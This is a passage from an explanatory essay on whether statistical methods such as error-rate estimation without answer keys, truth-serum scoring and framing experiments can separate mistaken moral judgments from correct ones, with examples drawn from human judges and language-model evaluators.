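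Pooling is still worthwhile in this example, and the Stanford entry argues that larger groups tend to do better, though it rejects the claim that huge groups are infallible. But pooling improves accuracy only in the ordinary cases. In the misleading ones, a person picked at random has a 30 per cent chance of being right and the majority has none, so one person's judgment would be a better guide to a society's prejudices than the majority view of a million people.

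### Principles as curves

So far, the learner has pooled many people's judgments on one case at a time. It can also use judgments on some cases to correct judgments on others, if the same moral principles apply to all of them. In *Why Health Is Not Special*, the economist Robin Hanson (2002) compares this to fitting a curve, where intuitions about particular cases are the data points, a set of principles is the curve, and reflective equilibrium is the search for the curve that fits best. A straight line through scattered points misses some of them by a lot, while a sufficiently wiggly curve passes through every point but follows the errors in the intuitions as well as the truth.

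A Bayesian chooses between curves by multiplying each curve's *prior* by its *likelihood*. The prior is how plausible the curve and its error process were before the data came in, and the likelihood is how probable the data would be if both were correct. The prior matters more when one expects larger errors, because an apparent bend in the curve may just be a cluster of mistakes. Two people with the same intuitions can therefore reach different equilibria. Someone who expects small errors will adjust her principles to fit nearly every intuition, while someone who expects large, correlated errors will mostly keep the principles he found plausible to begin with.

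Hanson applies this to the widespread feeling that health care is morally special, so that denying it to the poor is wrong even where denying them other goods would be acceptable. He argues that this feeling evolved because caring for the sick was a way to show loyalty to allies, and that people are unaware of this function. He recommends fitting principles to intuitions about other subjects and applying those principles to health care. This works only if the same principles hold there. If health care is special, the method will discard the evidence for it. Hanson acknowledges that no account of how health-care behaviour evolved is widely accepted, and his argument depends on one he developed himself.

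In his doctoral thesis in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) develops Hanson's idea and insists that it is more than an analogy. He replies to the objection some philosophers would make, that ethics is not an empirical subject, by arguing that the same reasoning works in mathematics. If a test for continuity fails 20 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, running it 100 times will settle whether a function is continuous. Repeating the test is useless if it always fails on certain unknown types of function.

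He also compares two compasses. The first is often wrong, but its errors are independent and average out to zero, so anyone who watches it long enough can find north. The second wavers around a single reading taken from the first. It is better than nothing, but watching it longer won't correct the error in that reading.

### How much unlimited data are worth

A simple model with normal distributions gives the value of a compass like the second one. Suppose a learner's principles suggest a rating of 3 for some act, and its uncertainty about the idealized rating has a variance of 1. People's ratings share a bias that might go in either direction. The learner's beliefs about this bias are independent of its beliefs about the act, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each rating also contains independent noise with a variance of 1. After *n* ratings, the learner's best estimate gives their average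 a weight of

*w* = 1 / (1 + 1 + 1/*n*)

and gives the prior guess of 3 the remaining weight. The numerator is the prior variance, and the denominator adds the prior variance, the bias variance and what is left of the noise. The weight on people's judgments is 0.33 after one rating and 0.48 after ten, and it never reaches one half.

If an unlimited number of ratings average 5, the learner's estimate is therefore 4. The idealized rating and the bias must add up to 5, but the data do not show how much of the 2-point difference from the expected average belongs to each. The learner splits it evenly only because it assigned the two quantities equal variances. With a bias variance of 4, the ratings would get a weight of one fifth and the estimate would be 3.4. A large bias of known size and direction would not distort the estimate, because the learner could subtract it.

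The model also shows why this is a failure of identification. A second learner whose principles suggest a rating of 7, but who otherwise agrees with the first, ends up at 6. The two learners began 4 points apart and remain 2 points apart after seeing the same unlimited data.

### Counterexamples

Beckstead concludes that philosophers are too quick to reject a theory because of a few counterexamples. For instance, he has seen them reject utilitarianism about value mainly because it implies that enough headaches would be worse than a death. Anyone can invent dozens of variations on this case, but they add little evidence against the theory if a single error would affect them all.

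Suppose each intuition is right 80 per cent of the time, and several intuitions conflict with a moral theory but agree with its rival. One such counterexample multiplies the odds against the theory by 4, because the intuition has an 80 per cent chance of occurring if the rival is true, rather than 20. Five independent counterexamples multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, but five variations on one case multiply them only by 4 if the intuitions about them are all right or all wrong together.

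Some counterexamples deserve much more weight. Average utilitarianism is the theory that an outcome is better if people's average well-being is higher. Derek Parfit pointed out that, on this theory, a hell full of people in agony gets better if more people join it who suffer slightly less. Beckstead thinks people find average utilitarianism attractive when they consider trade-offs between how many well-off people there are and how good their lives are. Parfit's case applies the theory to people who are badly off, and people are confident that adding miserable lives makes things worse.

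As evidence of how much error to expect in moral judgments, Beckstead cites the moral record of past societies, experiments on biased judgment, and contradictions among judgments that people hold with confidence. Larry Temkin gives an example of such a contradiction. In the first outcome, two people receive electric shocks for nine years. Each later outcome doubles the number of people, shortens the shocks by a tenth, and seems worse than the one before. By the two-hundredth outcome, about 10⁶⁰ people receive shocks for less than a quarter of a second, and most people think that this is better than the first outcome. These judgments cannot all be right if "worse than" is transitive, meaning that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Contradictions like this are useful because they reveal an error without any access to idealized verdicts, though they do not reveal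 which judgment is mistaken.

### Overfitting

In statistics, a curve *overfits* when it follows its data so closely that it predicts new cases badly. In *Moral Overfitting*, forthcoming in *Philosophical Studies*, Powers argues that ethicists run the same risk and have no accepted way to guard against it. In the trolley problem, for example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one. Philosophers propose a principle about when this is permissible, invent a case in which the principle gives the wrong answer, and add a clause to deal with it. In one of Frances Kamm's cases, a deadly tractor is also heading for the five, and diverting the trolley makes it hit a person whose body stops the tractor. Intuitions about such a case may be mostly noise, and revising a principle to fit them may make it worse at predicting verdicts on ordinary cases.

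Scientists can detect overfitting by testing the finished model on data they set aside. Powers doubts that this would work in ethics, because it is unclear which cases to set aside and whether ethicists have enough good data to spare. There is also nothing to check the predictions against. No observation can show whether the bystander should divert the trolley in the way that a clear sky shows that a forecast of clouds was wrong.

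Powers suggests giving priority to cases generated by a simple rule such as "you can harm one person to save many". This rule covers the original trolley case and the variant in which someone pushes a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, but arguably not the tractor case. If a principle fails on the tractor case, it may be better not to revise the principle.

That would limit the influence of noise, but it would do little about shared bias, as Powers's own main example shows. Immanuel Kant's principle that one must never treat people merely as means makes no distinction between men and women, yet Kant defended the husband's superiority in marriage, as his contemporaries did. Powers describes this as a model with an extra clause that someone could have added to fit popular opinion. But marriage is an ordinary case that any simple rule would include. And if a researcher had tested the extra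 clause on a fresh sample of eighteenth-century judgments about women, it would have predicted them very well. A principle fitted to noise predicts new judgments poorly, but one fitted to a shared prejudice predicts them well because they contain the same prejudice.

### Is simplicity a moral assumption?

The remaining defence is to favour simple principles from the start. Powers would use simplicity only to break ties between models that are equally good in all other relevant respects. Beckstead thinks people who already value simplicity could give it much more weight. For example, someone torn between rule consequentialism and a theory with many separate duties might move significantly towards rule consequentialism after learning that moral intuitions are less reliable than she thought.

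A preference for simplicity therefore has moral consequences. If morality consists of many separate duties, a learner with this preference will discard some of them as errors, and the less weight it gives people's judgments, the more it will discard. Beckstead acknowledges that Thomas Nagel and Temkin are deeply sceptical about the value of simplicity in ethics. He doesn't try to answer them, and says his arguments do not rely heavily on simplicity. His case for giving more weight to priors applies whatever the priors favour, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

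The attraction of general principles may itself be a bias. Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, attribute it to the *generic overgeneralization effect*, people's tendency to accept a universal claim because a looser generalization is true. People who know that ducks lay eggs will often agree that all ducks do, although males do not. Similarly, someone who rightly believes that lying is wrong may come to believe that every lie is wrong. Lerner and Leslie argue that people are therefore not justified in accepting general moral principles simply because they find them intuitive.

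If principles and intuitions about cases are both unreliable, combining them helps only to the extent that their errors have different causes. If we treat the principle's rating and the average of unlimited human ratings as two judges, each with an error variance of 1, the earlier formula with *n* = 2 gives their average an error variance of (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. This variance is 0.5 if the errors are independent and 0.9 if the correlation is 0.8. Some correlation is likely, because people tend to learn their principles and their intuitions from the same parents and teachers. But it need not be complete, since Kant shared his contemporaries' opinion of marriage and still wrote down a principle that conflicts with it.

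## Can disagreement among judges reveal who is reliable without an answer key?

A majority vote gives every judge the same weight, so it fails when most judges are wrong. A learner given each judge's error rates could do better, but measuring those rates seems to require an answer key. Medical researchers have long had this problem with diagnostic tests. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) reports that about a third of articles evaluating such tests used no well-defined standard of comparison. Statisticians found that patterns of agreement and disagreement can sometimes replace the answer key if the judges' errors meet one demanding condition.

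### Estimating answers and error rates together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a method for estimating each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. As Walter and Irwig recount, they studied five anaesthetists who rated the same patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. Applied to moral judgments, the algorithm works as follows:

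1. Guess the idealized verdict on every case, usually by taking the majority verdict.
2. Treat the guesses as an answer key, and estimate how often each judge misses wrong acts and condemns innocent ones.
3. Use these error rates to calculate the probability that each act is wrong.
4. Replace the guesses with these probabilities, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose half of all acts are wrong, and Ada judges 90 per cent of cases correctly, Ben 80 per cent and Cleo 70 per cent, whether or not the act is wrong. Ada condemns an act that the other two approve of. The chance of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 if the act is wrong, and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 if it is not. In step 3, the two possibilities therefore come out almost equally likely, even though the vote is two to one against Ada.

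Multiplying the three probabilities is legitimate only if the judges' errors are independent given the truth. In symbols, where *v* is the idealized verdict and *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ are the actual judgments,

P(*y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ | *v*) = P(*y*₁ | *v*) P(*y*₂ | *v*) P(*y*₃ | *v*).

The judges may agree often because they are often right. But among wrong acts, knowing that Ben missed one must not help predict whether Ada missed it too, and among innocent acts, knowing that Ben condemned one must not help predict whether Ada did. A shared upbringing violates this condition, just as it undermines the jury theorem.

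### Why three judges can be enough

Now suppose the learner sees only the verdicts of Ada, Ben and Cleo and does not know how accurate each judge is. A verdict of "wrong" counts as +1 and a verdict of "permissible" as −1. A judge's *margin* is the share of cases the judge gets right minus the share the judge gets wrong, which is 0.8 for Ada, 0.6 for Ben and 0.4 for Cleo.

A judge's score on a case is the correct score multiplied by +1 if she is right and by −1 if she is mistaken. When the learner multiplies two judges' scores, the correct score appears twice and cancels out. The product is +1 if the judges agree and −1 if they disagree. If their errors are independent, its average is the product of their margins. The learner can therefore observe the following figures without an answer key.

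| Pair | Agree | Disagree | Difference | Product of margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben | 74% | 26% | 0.48 | 0.8 × 0.6 |
| Ada and Cleo | 66% | 34% | 0.32 | 0.8 × 0.4 |
| Ben and Cleo | 62% | 38% | 0.24 | 0.6 × 0.4 |

Multiplying the two differences that involve Ada and dividing by the remaining one cancels the margins of Ben and Cleo and leaves the square of Ada's:

√(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = √0.64 = 0.8.

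A margin of 0.8 means an accuracy of 90 per cent. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives the margins of Ben and Cleo. With only two judges, the learner would have a single number, 0.48, which fits accuracies of 90 and 80 per cent but also 98 and 75 per cent.

This calculation assumes that each judge is equally accurate on wrong acts and on innocent ones. If not, the learner can first subtract each judge's average score from all of her scores. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) show in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that the average product of two judges' adjusted scores equals the product of their margins times a factor that is the same for every pair. Each margin now comes from the average of the judge's accuracy on wrong acts and her accuracy on innocent acts, and the learner can still rank the judges by that average. Parisi and colleagues also use the adjusted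 products to choose starting guesses for Dawid and Skene's algorithm, which can otherwise settle on estimates that are not the best available.

In this more general case, each judge has two error rates, so three judges and an unknown share of wrong acts give seven unknowns. Three yes-or-no verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to 1, so seven of those frequencies are independent. Walter and Irwig conclude from such counts that the learner needs at least three judges unless it has further information.

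Counting does not prove that the solution is unique. The statistician Leo Goodman found a model with 14 unknowns and 15 independent numbers that still has infinitely many solutions. The proof for three judges comes from a theorem by Joseph Kruskal, which Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, applied to models of this kind. If the cases fall into *r* hidden classes, the solution is unique, except for the names of the classes, when

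*k*₁ + *k*₂ + *k*₃ ≥ 2*r* + 2.

Here *k* measures how well a judge's answers separate the classes. With two classes, it is 2 for any judge who condemns wrong acts and innocent acts at different rates, and 1 for a judge who condemns them at the same rate. The values for three informative judges add up to 6, exactly the number required. If Cleo answered by tossing a coin, the total would be 5, and the formula for Ada's margin would reduce to zero divided by zero.

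The learner must also know the number of classes. If acts could be wrong, permissible or obligatory, but judges could only say "wrong" or "not wrong", then with five judges the theorem would guarantee a unique solution for almost all error rates.

### Two judges and two groups of cases

A second group of cases can take the place of a third judge. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, considered giving two tests to each person in two populations with different rates of a disease. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are four error rates and two disease rates to estimate. Each population's results supply three independent numbers, so there are six numbers for the six unknowns.

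They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The data came from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people at a sanatorium in Missouri. The method estimated that 2.7 per cent of the school district group and 72 per cent of the sanatorium group had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4 per cent of cases and the Tine test 3.1 per cent. The sanatorium researchers had also tested 362 patients whose tuberculosis was proven by bacterial culture, and the tests missed 3.0 and 3.3 per cent of these cases respectively.

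The agreement is impressive, especially since both tests look for a reaction in the skin of the arm, whereas Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But the culture results provided an answer key for the error rates, and moral judgments have no comparable key.

The assumption of constant error rates is also harder to defend for moral judgments. Suppose two judges rule on complaints against landlords in two districts, and both judges are stricter with immigrant landlords, most of whom live in the second district. The method would tend to count the extra condemnations as extra wrongdoing.

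Researchers make a similar assumption when they use language models to judge other AI systems. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) asked when such judges can reveal the true ranking of several systems without an answer key. If a judge only marks answers right or wrong, has the same error rates for every system and is better than chance, the ranking is identifiable even though the true scores are not, because a system with more answers marked wrong also has more wrong answers.

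With three or more grades, the ranking is no longer identifiable in general, even from infinite data. Suppose a judge grades the moral advice of two chatbots as bad (1), acceptable (2) or good (3). In the table, a *harsh* judge grades bad and good advice correctly but calls half of the acceptable advice bad.

| | Share graded 1, 2 and 3 | True average if the judge is accurate | True average if the judge is harsh |
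|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 50%, 10%, 40% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Chatbot B | 40%, 40%, 20% | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Chatbot A is better if the judge is accurate, but Chatbot B is better if the judge is harsh. Researchers face the same difficulty when they use people's ratings on a scale to compare the average wrongness of two groups of acts. Vossler and colleagues respond by stating their beliefs about judges as probabilities and varying them to see which rankings stay the same.

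Even with two grades, the ranking depends on judges' error rates staying constant. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates may depend on the records of behaviour it reads, so researchers cannot in general measure them on one AI agent and apply them to another.

### Judges who are reliably wrong

But 0.64 also has a negative square root, −0.8. With that margin, Ada is right only 10 per cent of the time, and Ben and Cleo must then be right 20 and 30 per cent of the time. These three would produce every pattern of verdicts as often as the original three, because people who reliably choose the wrong answer agree with each other as much as people who reliably choose the right one. Adding a hundred more judges doesn't help, since changing the sign of every margin leaves the product of any two margins the same.

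Allman and colleagues regard this kind of ambiguity as mostly harmless because it affects only the class labels. That is true for a biologist sorting bacteria into types, who can name the types later, but a moral learner that has sorted acts into two classes must still identify which class contains the wrong acts.

Hui and Walter found the same two mirror-image solutions and used prior knowledge of the standard test to choose between them. A test of any practical value must be positive more often in sick people than in healthy ones. Users of Dawid and Skene's algorithm usually make this choice implicitly. When they start it from the majority verdict, they assume that the majority is mostly right.

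A weaker assumption is enough to select an orientation. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) requires only that a judge accept correct answers more often than incorrect ones. The smallest AI model in its tests barely met this requirement, accepting 88 per cent of correct answers and 79 per cent of incorrect ones, and a majority vote over its ratings would be nearly useless.

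Mixed groups of reliable and reversed judges are also manageable. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues train a robot controller on several experts' comparisons of pairs of behaviours. The system learns a reward for each behaviour and a trust value for each expert. If *R* is the reward and *α* is the expert's trust value, the probability that the expert prefers behaviour A to behaviour B is

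σ(*α*(*R*(A) − *R*(B))),

where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. If A's reward is higher by 1, an expert with a trust value of 2 prefers A 88 per cent of the time. With a trust value of 0 the figure is 50 per cent, and with −2 it is 12 per cent. An expert with a negative value is still useful, because the system can reverse their answers.

Reversing every reward and every trust value leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so they cannot determine which orientation is correct. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by assuming that reliable experts outnumber reversed ones. Training begins with equal rewards and gives all experts equal weight, so the larger group determines the orientation. In simulations with a reliable majority, the system found the correct orientation about 99 per cent of the time.

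That assumption is reasonable for robot control, where most experts can recognize a successful movement, but it could do serious damage in ethics. If abolitionists were a minority among the experts and most comparisons concerned slavery, the abolitionists' trust values would become negative. The system would then count their condemnation of a practice as evidence in its favour, whereas a majority vote would only overrule them.

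A few trusted verdicts could also settle whether judges are mostly right or mostly wrong, but only for cases where people make the same kinds of error as in the trusted ones. Knowing that most people judge theft correctly does not show that most people judge factory farming correctly.

### Shared bias

Suppose instead that Ada, Ben and Cleo track only a common opinion in their society. This opinion matches the idealized verdict for 70 per cent of wrong acts and 70 per cent of innocent acts. Ada follows it 90 per cent of the time, Ben 80 per cent and Cleo 70 per cent, and their departures from it are independent.

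| Judge | Follows the common opinion | Estimate from the data | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 90% | 90% | 66% |
| Ben | 80% | 80% | 62% |
| Cleo | 70% | 70% | 58% |

Ada is right when she follows the opinion and it is correct (0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63), or when she departs from it and it is mistaken (0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03), so she is right 66 per cent of the time. The judges agree with each other exactly as often as in the original example, so the data are identical. The calculation recovers how well each judge follows whatever the judges have in common, which is the same as accuracy only if what they have in common is the truth.

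A fourth judge, Dora, forms her own opinions and is right 95 per cent of the time. She agrees with the common opinion in 68 per cent of cases, so the method estimates her accuracy at 68 per cent and ranks her last, although she is by far the best judge. Statistical tests would not detect the problem, because all four judges' answers are independent given the common opinion.

Parisi and colleagues study a similar problem, in which some of the judges form a "cartel" that pursues its own answers. When there are also several honest judges, the pattern of agreement no longer fits a single hidden answer key, and their method can resist the cartel if it is small enough. With several judges like Dora, a moral learner could also detect two blocs of opinion and estimate how often they coincide. But the same data would fit if the blocs exchanged roles, so the learner would have to decide which bloc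 was the cartel, and in moral disputes each side would say it was the other.

Less extreme correlations can mislead too. Walter and Irwig describe three radiologists who examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining of the lungs. The estimates suggested that one radiologist missed 36 per cent of cases, while the other two missed 24 and 25 per cent. The first may have been less accurate, or he may have used different criteria. Walter and Irwig note that the results are also consistent with correlated errors between the other two, which would make them look more accurate than they were.

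With three judges the learner cannot check for this, because it uses all seven numbers to estimate the seven unknowns. A fourth judge gives it 15 numbers for 9 unknowns, so it can test for independence. Walter and Irwig caution that the test may have low power and that a poor fit can have other causes. In Dora's case even a very powerful test would not reveal the problem, because the independence model fits perfectly and only its interpretation is wrong.

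Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, drop the assumption that judges err independently. They consider panels of AI models, whose errors may be related because the models are trained on overlapping text with similar methods. They prove that without further restrictions the panel's answers are compatible with any true share of wrong acts from 0 to 100 per cent. The proof supposes that each pattern of answers is equally common for wrong and innocent acts, so the answers carry no information about which acts are wrong. Assuming that the panel condemns wrong acts *at least* as often as innocent ones doesn't exclude this possibility. Any procedure that always reports a range, and whose range contains the true share at least 95 per cent of the time, must therefore report 0 to 100 per cent at least 90 per cent of the time.

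Outside information about accuracy narrows the range. If it limits how often a panel's majority makes each kind of mistake, Chen and colleagues' bounds give the same range as for a single judge with the same limits, whatever the correlations among the panel's members. A large panel therefore gives a narrower range than a single judge only if its majority is more accurate or the learner knows more about that accuracy.

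The outside evidence must not share the panel's bias. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) describes how researchers checking AI judges may trust a reference set that contains the judges' shared error, and then conclude that a second set with the same error is completely clean. Sunkavalli can estimate the contamination from at least two judges and two reference sets, but only by assuming that a single common factor causes the shared error, an assumption the data cannot establish.

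### When consensus is the target

The anthropologists A. Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder introduced cultural consensus theory in 1986 to learn what a culture believes without knowing in advance which informants are experts. The basic theory assumes that all informants share one answer key, that their answers are independent given that key, and that the fraction of answers a given informant knows is the same in every part of the questionnaire, with the informant guessing the rest.

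An informant who knows 80 per cent of the answers to yes-or-no questions will guess half of the rest correctly and so be right 90 per cent of the time. The fraction an informant knows is therefore the same quantity as Ada's margin, and researchers can work it out from agreement between informants in the same way. They also check whether one pattern accounts for most of the agreement. If two patterns stand out, the informants may belong to two cultures.

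This is a sensible way to find out which acts a community considers wrong, because the community's shared belief is the correct answer to that question. It does not test whether the belief would survive better information or impartial reflection. Applied to Kant's contemporaries, the theory would probably have rated the most conventional defenders of husbands' authority as the most knowledgeable about their culture.

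In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues apply a version of Dawid and Skene's idea to AI models. They collected 42,501 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Several language models rated how acceptable the behaviour was, from 0 to 1, according to each of five moral outlooks, including justice, virtue and utilitarianism. An algorithm then estimated a collective verdict and how reliably each model tracked it.

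The method handles noise well. When Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that assigned 0 or 1 at random, simple averages followed the fake model more closely than they followed any real one, because its extreme ratings outweighed the others' moderate ones. The fake model had little effect on the results of their algorithm.

They also retrained part of Llama 2 13B, the model that agreed least with the group, to bring it closer to the collective verdict. Its agreement score for deontology (the view that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences) rose from 38 to 59 on a scale of 0 to 100. But when the group contained only four Llama models that agreed poorly with one another, retraining the weakest made its scores worse.

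Yuan and colleagues interpret successful retraining as a sign that the collective verdict contains coherent moral knowledge. It is good evidence of coherence, but a model could also learn to reproduce a consistent prejudice. Elsewhere they say that they seek coherence rather than correctness because everyday dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers. The way the dilemmas were summarized is another reason not to treat their reliability estimates as measures of accuracy. GPT-4o mini wrote the summaries that all the models judged, and it also agreed with the collective verdict more than any other model on four of the five outlooks. This may reflect better judgment, but its summaries may also have emphasized the details that influenced its own verdicts.

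### Asking people to predict one another

Some other methods ask people to answer a question and also predict what share of others will give each answer. In 2004 the economist Drazen Prelec published one such method in *Science*, a scoring system he called a Bayesian truth serum. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted. If 30 per cent choose an answer and the typical prediction was 15 per cent, those who chose it receive the natural logarithm of 30/15, about 0.69. People also receive points for accurate predictions.

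This rewards honesty because people with an opinion tend to treat it as evidence that others hold it too, and therefore expect those who disagree to underestimate its popularity. Prelec proved that honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof requires many respondents who update their beliefs rationally and start from the same background assumptions. But it shows only that people do best by reporting what they believe, not that their beliefs are correct, so a slaveholder who sincerely considers slavery permissible maximizes his expected score by saying so.

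In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed in *Nature* that a similar comparison could find correct answers even when most people are wrong. Their rule is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predict. They asked, for example, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect many people to say yes, because they know the mistake is common. "No" is therefore more popular than predicted.

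Suppose everyone knows that 90 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60 per cent if it were not. People who are unsure will predict a figure between the two, so the average prediction will exceed 60 per cent. Philadelphia is not the capital, so only 60 per cent say yes. "Yes" is therefore less popular than predicted, and the rule correctly selects "no". Across tests that included state capitals, general knowledge, medical diagnosis and art prices, the rule made about 21 per cent fewer errors than majority voting.

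This rule improves on methods that use votes alone, because it can overturn a majority without knowing which judges are reliable. For moral questions, it could favour a well-informed minority. Suppose 30 per cent of a town condemn slavery. The defenders of slavery predict that 10 per cent will condemn it, and the abolitionists, who know they are a minority, predict 20 per cent. The average prediction is 13 per cent, so condemnation is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it.

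The argument from Philadelphia depends on a known relationship between opinion and truth. To apply it to slavery, people would have to know how many of their neighbours would condemn slavery if it were wrong and how many would if it were permissible, and the first number would have to be larger. If people simply absorbed their views from their parents, the two numbers might be the same, and any surprise in the vote would have some other cause. Prelec and his colleagues could also check their rule against correct answers, such as the state capitals, but no comparable record exists for disputed moral questions.

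The predictions can also be biased, because people often overestimate how many others share their opinions. If the abolitionists predicted that 60 per cent of the town would condemn slavery, and its defenders predicted 20 per cent, the average prediction would be 32 per cent. Condemnation would then be slightly less popular than predicted, so the rule would select the defenders' answer.

A view can also be more common than people predict because those who hold it hide it. Suppose 30 per cent of the town privately think that employers may refuse to hire immigrants, but they rarely admit it. The others predict that 10 per cent hold this view, and those who hold it predict 20 per cent. These figures are the same as in the first slavery example, so the rule selects the prejudiced view just as it selected abolition.

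## Can experiments show which judgments are mistaken, and what people would judge under better conditions?

Unlike the methods described so far, experiments change the circumstances in which people judge to see whether their verdicts change. Suppose researchers describe one act in two ways and give each participant one description at random. They find that 70 per cent of the people who read the first description condemn the act, compared with 40 per cent of those who read the second. If the wording doesn't affect whether the act is wrong, some of these people are mistaken, and the researchers can calculate a minimum error rate without knowing which verdict is correct.

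### A minimum error rate

Let *s* be the share of people whose idealized verdict is that the act is wrong. This share is the same in both groups, because the researchers assigned people at random and the wording changes nothing that matters. The share of a group who condemn the act can differ from *s* only if some of them err, so the error rate is at least |0.7 − *s*| in the first group and at least |0.4 − *s*| in the second. Whatever the value of *s*, these add up to at least 0.3, so the average of the two error rates is at least 15 per cent.

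The calculation doesn't show who is mistaken. If *s* is 0.4, everyone who read the second description may be right, and if it is 0.7, everyone who read the first may be. The true error rate can also be far above the minimum, because people can be wrong under both descriptions. For example, slaveholders who approved of slavery under every wording would have a minimum error rate of zero.

The reasoning so far allows different people to have different idealized verdicts. If the act has one correct verdict for everyone, the minimum share of mistaken judgments rises to 45 per cent, because 55 per cent of all participants condemned the act and 45 per cent did not. But that figure follows from the disagreement alone, and it would be the same if 55 per cent had condemned the act under each description.

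The gap between the groups does not establish the chance that a participant would have answered differently in the other group, but Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, treats it as that chance. In one of her examples, an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, Nick lies to Kathy about a defect in the car he is selling her. Some participants read a version in which the two are strangers and later one in which they are friends, and 88 per cent of them rated the lie to a friend as worse. Among participants who read the versions in the opposite order, 66 per cent did. Demaree-Cotton infers a 22 per cent chance that the order determined a participant's answer and a 78 per cent chance that it made no difference.

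But 22 per cent is only the minimum share of people who would switch. The same two percentages would result if 34 per cent switched in one direction and 12 per cent in the other. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) also objects that a difference between groups is not the chance that the description determines a randomly chosen person's judgment. Researchers can measure switching directly by showing both versions to the same people, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. However, a person's first answer may influence the second.

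### Framing and order

A *framing effect* is a change in people's answers caused by how a case is described. In the best-known example, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people in 1981 to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The certain programme was chosen by 72 per cent of people, but by only 22 per cent when the researchers said that 400 people would die under it.

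McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants that compared positive descriptions of moral choices, such as lives saved, with negative ones, such as lives lost. In experiments that gave each description to a separate group, the average effect was half a standard deviation. It fell to 0.22 standard deviations after a correction for *publication bias*, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than negative ones. If an act divides opinion evenly and people's attitudes follow a normal distribution, the uncorrected effect means that about 60 per cent would condemn the act under one description and 40 per cent under the other. With the corrected effect, the split is about 54 and 46 per cent. The average error rate across the two descriptions is then at least 10 per cent for the uncorrected effect and 4 per cent for the corrected one. These rates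 are modest, but they include only the errors that a change of description can expose.

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of the cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, even though philosophers argue about these cases for a living. Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem, in random order. One was Switch, the original dilemma about diverting the vehicle. The other was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into its path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person there. Participants then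 chose between programmes in cases modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's.

| Answer | Group and conditions | Share giving the answer | Minimum average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The riskier programme is preferable | Philosophers, "die" or "saved" wording | 79% or 32% | 23.5% |
| The riskier programme is preferable | Other academics, "die" or "saved" wording | 83% or 43% | 20% |
| Push and Switch deserve the same rating | Everyone, Switch second or first | 45% or 24% | 10.5% |
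| Drop and Switch deserve the same rating | Everyone, Switch second or first | 70% or 46% | 12% |

The order mattered mainly for Switch. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), its average rating was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed Push or Drop. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or said they already had stable opinions about them, were no less affected by the order. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share who rated the two cases equally rose from 26 per cent when Switch came first to 56 per cent when it came second. The shift among other philosophers was smaller, from 42 to 52 per cent, though the difference between the two groups may be due to chance. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed that order affects moral philosophers' judgments.

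### Disgust and cleanliness

Some striking claims about irrelevant influences have not held up. In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Haidt reported that they had hypnotized people to feel disgust at an ordinary word, then asked them about Dan, a student who picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. About a third condemned him, and one explained that "it just seems like he's up to something". Other researchers reported that people's moral judgments changed after a film clip or foul-smelling spray meant to induce disgust, or after hand-washing or word puzzles meant to induce feelings of cleanliness.

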